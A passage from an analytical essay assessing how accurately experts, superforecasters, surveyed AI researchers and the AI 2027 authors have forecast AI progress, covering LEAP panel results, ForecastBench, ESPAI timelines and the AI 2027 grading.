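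These forecasters were predicting how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, not how well it would score on a test, so the two biology studies are compatible. Their results resemble Prieto's finding that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated some wider changes. It is also unsafe to correct every AI forecast upward, because someone who had learned from the virology test only that AI progress is faster than experts think would have predicted the trial's result less accurately.

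Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Their median forecast for the group using AI was 7% if the trial were repeated with 2026 models and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had first expected a large benefit in 2025, but now expected only a slow improvement over the next five years. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have tended to outpace near-term forecasts, and wonder whether the same will happen here. Nobody can tell whether the forecasters overcorrected until someone repeats the trial.

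## The monthly expert panel begun in 2025

The XPT followed the same people for only four months. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same group of people about AI roughly once a month and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and the results of the first three surveys, which the institute calls waves.

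### How the panel works

Those first waves drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, and twelve of the experts had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

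Each wave has five or six questions on a theme, such as AI in science or robotics. Panellists give a probability for an event, and usually 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a quantity. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, and the institute also awards prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

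Surveying the same people matters because experts disagree so much about AI. Murphy and colleagues split the variance of all the experts' forecasts into the average variance of the experts' individual distributions, which reflects each person's uncertainty, and the variance between their central forecasts, which reflects disagreement. Disagreement accounted for 51% of the total, so replacing some of the panel could easily move the median.

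Following individual panellists avoids this problem. It also lets the institute show them their own scores as questions resolve, then check whether their later forecasts improve. The institute planned to do both, and to start repeating old questions in the second year.

The number of experts who completed a survey still fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% before the third. The people who joined also differed from those who were invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the invited group, the medians barely changed, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as how closely people follow AI news.

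### Nine months of updating

The first question the panel repeated was about AI's impact on society by 2040, on the ten-level scale whose top level is the rise of humans. Panellists answered it in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Each panellist divides 100% among the levels, and the expected level is the average weighted by those probabilities. For example, moving 10 percentage points from level 7 to level 9 raises the expected level by 0.2.

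Among experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute compared only the 264 who had completed both waves, about two-thirds of those who had answered any of the first three surveys. The average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Among the public it rose by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25.

About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If these shares refer to the 264 people, roughly 40 made a large upward move and 29 a large downward one. A gap at least that big would occur about one time in four even if large moves were equally likely in both directions.

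The levels that forecasters thought most likely changed more clearly. The share of experts who chose level 8, "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025, but by 2026 level 8 was their most common choice too. Both groups therefore came to expect more from AI, a reasonable change after it had beaten many forecasts.

### A vote share mistaken for a probability

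Another question from the first wave described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of eight-hour freelance coding jobs. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best described AI progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the original paper reported as a 23% chance that it would happen.

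The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid because people judge the same progress differently. That expert would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. Another expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous whatever happens would also answer 23%.

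The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in the paper and in its launch post, as a reader confirmed in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The figure now describes how experts think the panel will vote. Later answers to this question will also be hard to use for tracking beliefs about AI, because they could change just because panellists expect more or less agreement among themselves.

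In Wave 8 the institute avoided the problem by asking a similar question about an event that either happens or doesn't, so a probability is a suitable answer. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. If a majority does come to agree, the median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

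### The first forecasts to come due

The institute does not appear to have published an accuracy report for the whole panel, though it has commented on particular questions. In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared the groups' forecasts with events. The table lists the panel's median forecasts alongside what had happened by then.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
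|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | | | At least 33% |
| US work hours assisted by AI, 2025 | 4% | | | 5.7% |
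| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | | $90bn | | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | Similar to experts | Similar to experts | Solved in September 2026 |

Every outcome was above the forecast, but the misses differ a lot in size and in what they show.

#### Mathematics and coding tests

The experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was about 10 points too low. This was an ordinary miss, since the result was just below the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%. The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were much worse. The median expert's 75th percentiles for those years were 70% and 93%, and AI had passed both by September 2026.

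Respondents to the AI Digest survey had forecast the same end-of-2025 score about half a year earlier, and their median of 40% was almost exactly right. The LEAP experts did worse, despite having more recent evidence and a shorter period to forecast. This may be partly because the two groups started from different figures. LEAP panellists saw a best score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, whereas many of the earlier respondents had seen the higher figure OpenAI had reported for o3. That figure was less reliable, but it may have helped the earlier group by raising its forecast.

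In Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast of 33% after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

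A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. An AI system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck could explain some of GPT-5.2's result, since many systems take the test and only the best score counts. A score of 53% would mean solving eight problems, which a system with the same 14% chance would do less than once in a thousand attempts.

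The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and noted that forecasters in the XPT had done the same. Panellists could read this in the Wave 4 results months before they made their Wave 8 forecasts.

#### Use at work and revenue

Experts expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*. Todd gives the 2025 result as 5.7%. The starting figure was wrong, so this gap may not mean that experts underestimated AI's progress again.

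The institute had told panellists that the share was 2%, based on an early version of a study by economists, and they expected it to double. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If that was the true starting share, it rose by only about 40%, to 5.7%, and the panel overestimated growth while underestimating the level. Even that rise is uncertain, because 5.7% is within the range for November 2024.

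The error in the revenue forecasts is harder to explain away. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90bn in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100bn by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38bn a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65bn by Todd's account. Forecasters had also badly underestimated revenue in the 2025 survey, so this error seems to have persisted.

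#### The Millennium Prize Problems

In summer 2025, LEAP panellists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another of the seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

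In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that settles the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI system, Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Both proofs appeared within about 15 months of the forecasts.

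An expert who gave 10% for 2027 would have a Brier score of 0.81 on that question. The experts' forecasts varied widely, though. A quarter of them gave 3% or less, a quarter gave 20% or more, and the highest tenth gave at least 44.5%. One such surprise is weak evidence about calibration.

In their written reasons, many panelists with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that the world would see the solution within a year or a year and a half. Others dismissed such statements as corporate promotion, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who thought AI was nowhere near contributing anything serious on the problems. Hassabis's timing was off by only a couple of months, but a different company announced the solution, so forecasters who relied on his statement were right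 to expect rapid progress, though partly for the wrong reason.

Some forecasts were low mainly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Many panellists argued that this delay made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. Anyone who thought the question required an award would have been right to give almost no chance for 2027, because a proof published in September 2026 cannot win before September 2028. The median of 10% therefore reflects doubts about the waiting period as well as doubts about AI's ability.

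#### Which groups did best

Only two of the table's forecasts were for dates that had passed by October 2026, both in 2025. In the other rows, AI reached or passed the forecast level early. Counting these early results before the remaining forecasts come due exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress, as it could have in the 2021 audit of Metaculus. The FrontierMath and coding misses are too large for this to be the whole explanation. But the table does not amount to seven underestimates out of seven forecasts, particularly since three of its rows concern the same test. Todd adds that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right.

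Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had done better, and that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thought that someone who took the leaders' six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done well.

The LEAP medians support Todd's view of the public, who expected FrontierMath scores of only 50% by 2030, but give much less support to the ranking of superforecasters below experts. In the XPT, experts gave the benchmark results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, but in LEAP the two groups made similar forecasts for FrontierMath. Superforecasters remained more cautious about some physical technologies. They expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while experts expected 20%.

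The gap on mathematics might be smaller because superforecasters learned from their earlier errors. The choice of participants might also explain it, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI specialists.

### The time-horizon forecasts of spring 2026

Wave 8 is a better test of learning, because many panellists had been forecasting for most of a year and the 2025 results were known. Panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

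| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast and only slightly below the other two medians, with more than seven months to go.

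The experts' median is almost exactly what the old trend would have given. METR had once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and at that rate 1.5 hours in late April becomes 3.4 hours at the end of December. But *METR Time Horizons* had estimated in early 2026 that they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, which would give about 7.5 hours. The same post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, so there was a reasonable case for a lower forecast. Still, the experts' median includes almost none of the acceleration that METR had already measured.

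Time horizons rise in steps when companies release new models, so the jump in May exaggerates the problem somewhat. A doubling in under three weeks was never going to continue. Todd thought in October that a forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time also fits the faster trend.

If the 80% horizon ends the year at six hours, it will have doubled twice since the survey opened, and the median expert will have predicted 59% of that growth, measured in doublings. If it ends at 7.5 hours, the share will be 51%. In Wave 1, experts predicted about 55% of the gain on FrontierMath over the rest of 2025. The comparison is rough because the FrontierMath gain is measured in percentage points, but it shows no sign that the panel had improved.

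The median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 but did not expect eight hours until 2030. That implies a doubling only about every two and a half to three years, far slower than any rate METR had measured. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder slowdown, with a doubling every 10 to 20 months. Some panellists may have doubted that METR would keep measuring such long tasks, which would make the median date later without any change in their view of AI.

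Later waves add little evidence on whether forecasters have improved. In Wave 9, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists considered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits such as longer lives and economic growth. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, often for outcomes in 2050 or 2100. Only the forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be scored, and most of those won't resolve for decades. One exception is the median expert's forecast that American chatbot users will value a month of AI access in 2026 at about $450.

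### When AI would match superforecasters

The panel has also predicted progress in AI forecasting. The institute runs ForecastBench, on which AI systems give probabilities for future events. As Epoch AI explains, nobody knows the outcomes when the systems make their forecasts, so the outcomes can't be in their training data. Some questions come from databases of figures such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms. The institute compares the systems with superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024.

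Predictions of when AI would match superforecasters had varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cited a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In Wave 5, whose results the institute published in February 2026, panellists predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reported median predictions of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters and sells their forecasts.

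By July 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, and those for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the systems are as good as superforecasters. But Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions, which no named system had done before.

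Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems were being compared with superforecasters' performance at a single point in time. The superforecasters had answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, although they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

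The company's other main complaint was about the questions. Even some from prediction platforms, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on data that AI can look up quickly. AI systems may also copy the market prices they are given. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI had matched superforecasters at their best, but they don't justify the panel's forecasts. The panellists were predicting the result on ForecastBench, and Good Judgment's own account shows that many of them already knew its weaknesses. Several had argued that the fixed human score and repeated AI attempts would make an early AI win more likely, which gave them a reason to choose earlier dates. The superforecasters, who were among the most explicit about these flaws, did choose the earliest dates. The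 question requires AI to win, not just draw level, so the forecasts haven't yet failed. But since AI was level with the superforecasters on the benchmark in mid-2026, 2030 and 2033 look much too late.

Recent contests against people who are still forecasting weaken the snapshot objection. Good Judgment had pointed out in July that Metaculus' professional forecasters were beating AI by a large margin, but newer results no longer show this. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over a team of the best AI systems fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer lead was far too small to be statistically significant. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his year-old judgement that AI could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville works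 with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the public rankings also support his new view. AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup that August.

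## Repeated surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest record of what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It has kept most of the questions the same since 2016, so any change in the answers is unlikely to come from new wording.

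The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in summer 2022, 2,778 in October 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The results of the last round appeared only in 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That round was smaller than the 2023 one, so AI Impacts' description of it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time can't be right.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report response rates of 17% for 2022 and 15% for 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. Authors from NeurIPS and ICML made up 58% of the 2023 respondents and gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the wider invitation probably doesn't explain the changes between the two rounds.

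### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve for each milestone. Half the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for AI to be that likely to have reached the milestone. The other half see three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the chance that AI will reach the milestone within each. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points. They then average the curves, so the group's probability for 2040 is the mean of everyone's probability for 2040. They report the year in which this average reaches 50%.

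That date can be far from the median researcher's answer, though people often describe it that way. Suppose nine researchers give an event a 2% chance by 2040 and a tenth gives it 90%. The average is 10.8%, while the median is 2%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found this pattern in the 2023 answers about when AI could do every job. Most people put the chance by 2040 near zero, and a minority put it very high. For later years, the answers near zero hold the average down, and the averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

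A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, Adamczewski found that the type of curve made little difference to the group's result. The wording of the question had a much larger effect.

### How the dates moved

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation.

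| Round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The forecast date for every task moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecast date for all occupations came 48 years closer in the same 14 months. Grace and colleagues tested both 14-month changes among the respondents who gave years rather than probabilities, and both were statistically significant (p = 0.0001 and 0.0052).

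Forecasts for narrower milestones changed much less. For 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the predicted date moved one year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Because the rounds were 14 months apart, the average predicted wait shrank by a little over two years.

Compared with 2016, however, the 2023 respondents gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks. Researchers seem to have lowered their expectations during years of fast progress, although most of them said in every round that progress in their own area had sped up. The survey method may explain part of the shift. The fitted curves start on the day of the survey, so they can't include earlier dates, and AI Impacts kept asking about old tasks whether or not AI had already done them. A task that the 2016 respondents expected by 2022 therefore had to get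 a later date in 2023, even from someone who thought AI could already do it.

The subtitle of the 2024 report says that researchers expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates for human-level AI moved closer again. However, the forecast date for at least one mathematics question did not move closer.

### Why two wordings give dates 69 years apart

Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Respondents should therefore expect machines to be able to do every job no later than they can do every task. In each of the three rounds, respondents have put the date for jobs at least 69 years later than the date for tasks.

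Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the task version includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation version follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

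The answers also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, forecasts from respondents who gave years reached a 50% chance for every task in 17 years, while forecasts from those who gave probabilities reached it in 34. In the raw answers, the median respondent in the first group gave 20 years for a 50% chance, but the median respondent in the second gave a 30% chance within 20 years.

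Answers to a third version of the question give some support to the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years forecast for every task and far from the 93 years forecast for all occupations.

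A bias that stays the same from round to round cancels out when comparing rounds, and AI Impacts used all the versions each time. The direction of the 2023 shift is therefore fairly reliable. Both dates moved closer, and even the slower half of the 2023 sample expected every task within 34 years, compared with 37 for the whole 2022 sample. But the size of the shift is either 13 or 48 years, depending on the question. Between 2016 and 2022 even the direction is unclear, because the date for every task moved one year closer while the date for all occupations moved 28 years further away.

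Such large effects also suggest that many respondents have no settled date in mind and form one from whatever the question brings to mind. In October 2023, that would have included a year of headlines about chatbots. Adamczewski combined the two versions of the 2023 question and got a 50% date of 2073, but found that others had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date. The popular account of a 13-year shift to 2047 therefore leaves out the answers about occupations, which gave later dates.

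### Milestones that AI has reached

Nobody can score the forecast dates for human-level AI yet, but AI has reached some of the narrower milestones. The survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. This makes exact dates hard to establish, and AI Impacts, unlike a prediction platform, has no procedure for settling them. The achievement dates below are therefore the latest plausible ones, and the first three are rough.

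| Milestone | Round | Date with a 50% chance | Latest date of achievement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating text as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About 2023 | About 1 year late |
| Writing a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 | About 3 years late |
| Fine-tuning a language model without help | 2023 | By 2028 | End of 2025 | At most about 3 years late |
| Proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2023 | About 2045 | August 2026 | About 19 years late |
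| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | About 2050 | September 2026 | About 24 years late |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years late |

Translation improved gradually and varies by language, so a date several years before or after 2023 would also be defensible. The date for essays depends on the standard required. ChatGPT could write a passable essay in November 2022, and GPT-4 could write a better one four months later. The date for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, is an inference from RE-Bench, which covers similar work but not the survey's exact task. The best AI system had outscored an expert's solutions on RE-Bench by the end of 2025.

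The two mathematics dates for 2023 come from VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, which lists waits of 22 and 27 years. The main dispute about theorems is what counts as publishable. The date in the table follows Cotra, who thought AI had met the standard in spirit by August 2026. A strict reader might choose a later date, but this would hardly change the 19-year error.

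All the dates in the table were too late, by a few years at most for language and programming and by decades for mathematics. The table includes only milestones that AI has reached, so it can't show how often researchers' dates were too early. Respondents in 2016 predicted 2027 for truck driving and 2031 for retail sales, and respondents in subsequent rounds predicted later dates for both. If machines still can't do everything a truck driver does by the end of 2027, the 2016 date will have been too early and the later respondents will have been right to change it.

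Only one task in the table, the famous open problem, has dates from two rounds, so it is the only one that can show whether later rounds made smaller errors on tasks that were still open. Its error grew from about 24 years to 28. That difference could easily be noise, since each task in 2023 had only about 250 answers and researchers disagreed widely, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if respondents were learning. Grace and colleagues mention that in July 2024, between the two rounds, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The later respondents could take this into account, but they gave a later date.

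### The open problem in full

According to Todd, the median estimate in a December 2024 survey was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

The result doesn't depend much on full validation, which Todd noted in October could take several years. The proof is computer-checked, and the survey asked about solving a problem, not about publishing the solution or collecting the prize. The survey also gave Millennium problems only as an example, and Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, so rejecting the Navier–Stokes proof would move the date of achievement by only two months. Since the survey counts what a laboratory could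 do within a year, the milestone was arguably already feasible in late 2025.

One can use the 50% date to estimate the probability the researchers gave to a solution by September 2026, assuming the chance of a solution was the same every year. A 50% chance over 29 and a half years then works out at about 2.3% a year, or 4% over 21 months. The outcome would fall at the 4th percentile of the group's forecast, with a Brier score of about 0.92. The probability would be lower if the researchers expected progress to start slowly and then speed up. A constant yearly chance seems a reasonable guess, though, because it almost exactly matches the early part of the 2023 curve for every task, which gave 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

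The same calculation on the 2023 responses gives about a 7% chance of a solution by September 2026. Most of the fall from 7% to 4% would be expected because 14 months had passed without a solution. So researchers in 2024 thought a solution was about as far off as researchers in 2023 had thought, or slightly further.

Other forecasters expected a solution much sooner. Metaculus opened a similar question in October 2024, and an early median from 14 forecasters was December 2033, with a 39% chance before 2030. Those forecasters were 20 years closer than the researchers, even though their question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040 on a somewhat easier question. Both groups still expected the solution too late, but the ESPAI researchers, whose field this was, were furthest off.

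The wrong forecast for publishable theorems adds little to this one surprise, because both forecasts probably failed for the same reason. Researchers evidently did not expect AI to become good at research mathematics for decades.

### Respondents without scores

Each round surveys a new sample of researchers who published recently and agreed to answer. If the 2024 respondents had said 2030 instead of 2054, their forecast would have been far better than the one from 2023, but it wouldn't show that any individual had improved.

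The survey also lacks most of what helps people learn to forecast. Respondents give three numbers for each milestone and never see the curve that the analysts fit to them. AI Impacts pays people to take part, which raises the response rate, but doesn't pay more for accurate answers. It also doesn't score respondents or tell them how their earlier dates turned out, and they may not remember those dates. In Steinhardt's contest, by contrast, Hypermind's forecasters greatly improved their MATH forecasts after a public failure.

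Grace and colleagues doubt that the respondents are accurate forecasters, because they disagree so much and the wording of the questions strongly affects their answers. They argue that the guesses are still worth having because researchers know the technology. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. People with a cause to promote are therefore unlikely to dominate the sample, but most of the dates come from people who had not thought much about the question before AI Impacts asked them.

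## Forecasters who publish, grade and revise their own predictions

Some forecasters, unlike the researchers who answer the AI Impacts survey, check their own predictions, publish the results and explain their mistakes. They revise the same forecasts several times, so their records are the best evidence on whether forecasters overcorrect.

The AI Futures Project has kept the most detailed record. In April 2025, its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and far surpasses people in ability by the end of that year. The team included many dated numbers so that they could check the scenario later. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, so both thought events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario.

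### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300bn when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500bn in June, about two months later. OpenAI's actual valuation was $500bn in October, after about six months. Dividing two months by six gives a multiplier of about 0.33. The exact dates matter a lot over such short periods. Counting to the end of June instead of the beginning would give nearly 0.5.

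Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category of prediction and got figures from 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65% of the forecast pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator. By July 2026, newer data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

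The scenario greatly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when it reached only 74.5%. It slightly underestimated revenue, forecasting $18bn a year for OpenAI by the end of 2025, when the company was earning about $20bn. In August 2026, its authors said their largest error was overestimating public concern about AI. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had erred in the same direction on all three measures.

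Lifland and Kokotajlo mistakenly published two different forecasts for one measure, METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. They disclosed both figures. A reader who relied on the graph would have expected much faster progress than occurred.

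The increase from 65% to 70–90% doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up, because the authors changed the calculation in August. They removed some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these, for SWE-bench, had been among the scenario's worst misses. They also removed predictions about computing power for late 2025, most of which had been on pace, and began to grade AI's effect on software research separately for public and internal models. They didn't say what the August figure would have been under the February rules.

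An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, gave a more favorable estimate, placing reality only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. A delay of one month in about six means progress at roughly 83% of the scenario's pace. The review also claimed that essentially every prediction for August had come true by then, but that is too strong, since no system had reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified even by the end of the year.

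### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

The forecasters have moved their predicted dates for advanced AI both earlier and later. Their forecasts cover several milestones, which press reports have often confused. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters use "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

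The medians below come from the quarterly updates and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | | | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | | | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
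| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | | |

Some newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to later than 2027. They compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change.

Lifland moved his forecasts to later dates in July 2025 after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The AI Futures Project's new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

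In April 2026 the authors moved their dates earlier again. METR's newer measurements showed time horizons growing faster, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. A good part of the revision therefore came from a judgement about how capable an automated coder would need to be, rather than from faster measured progress.

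The August update changed less. It added two new ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on company revenue. Both gave dates close to those from the time-horizon method, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

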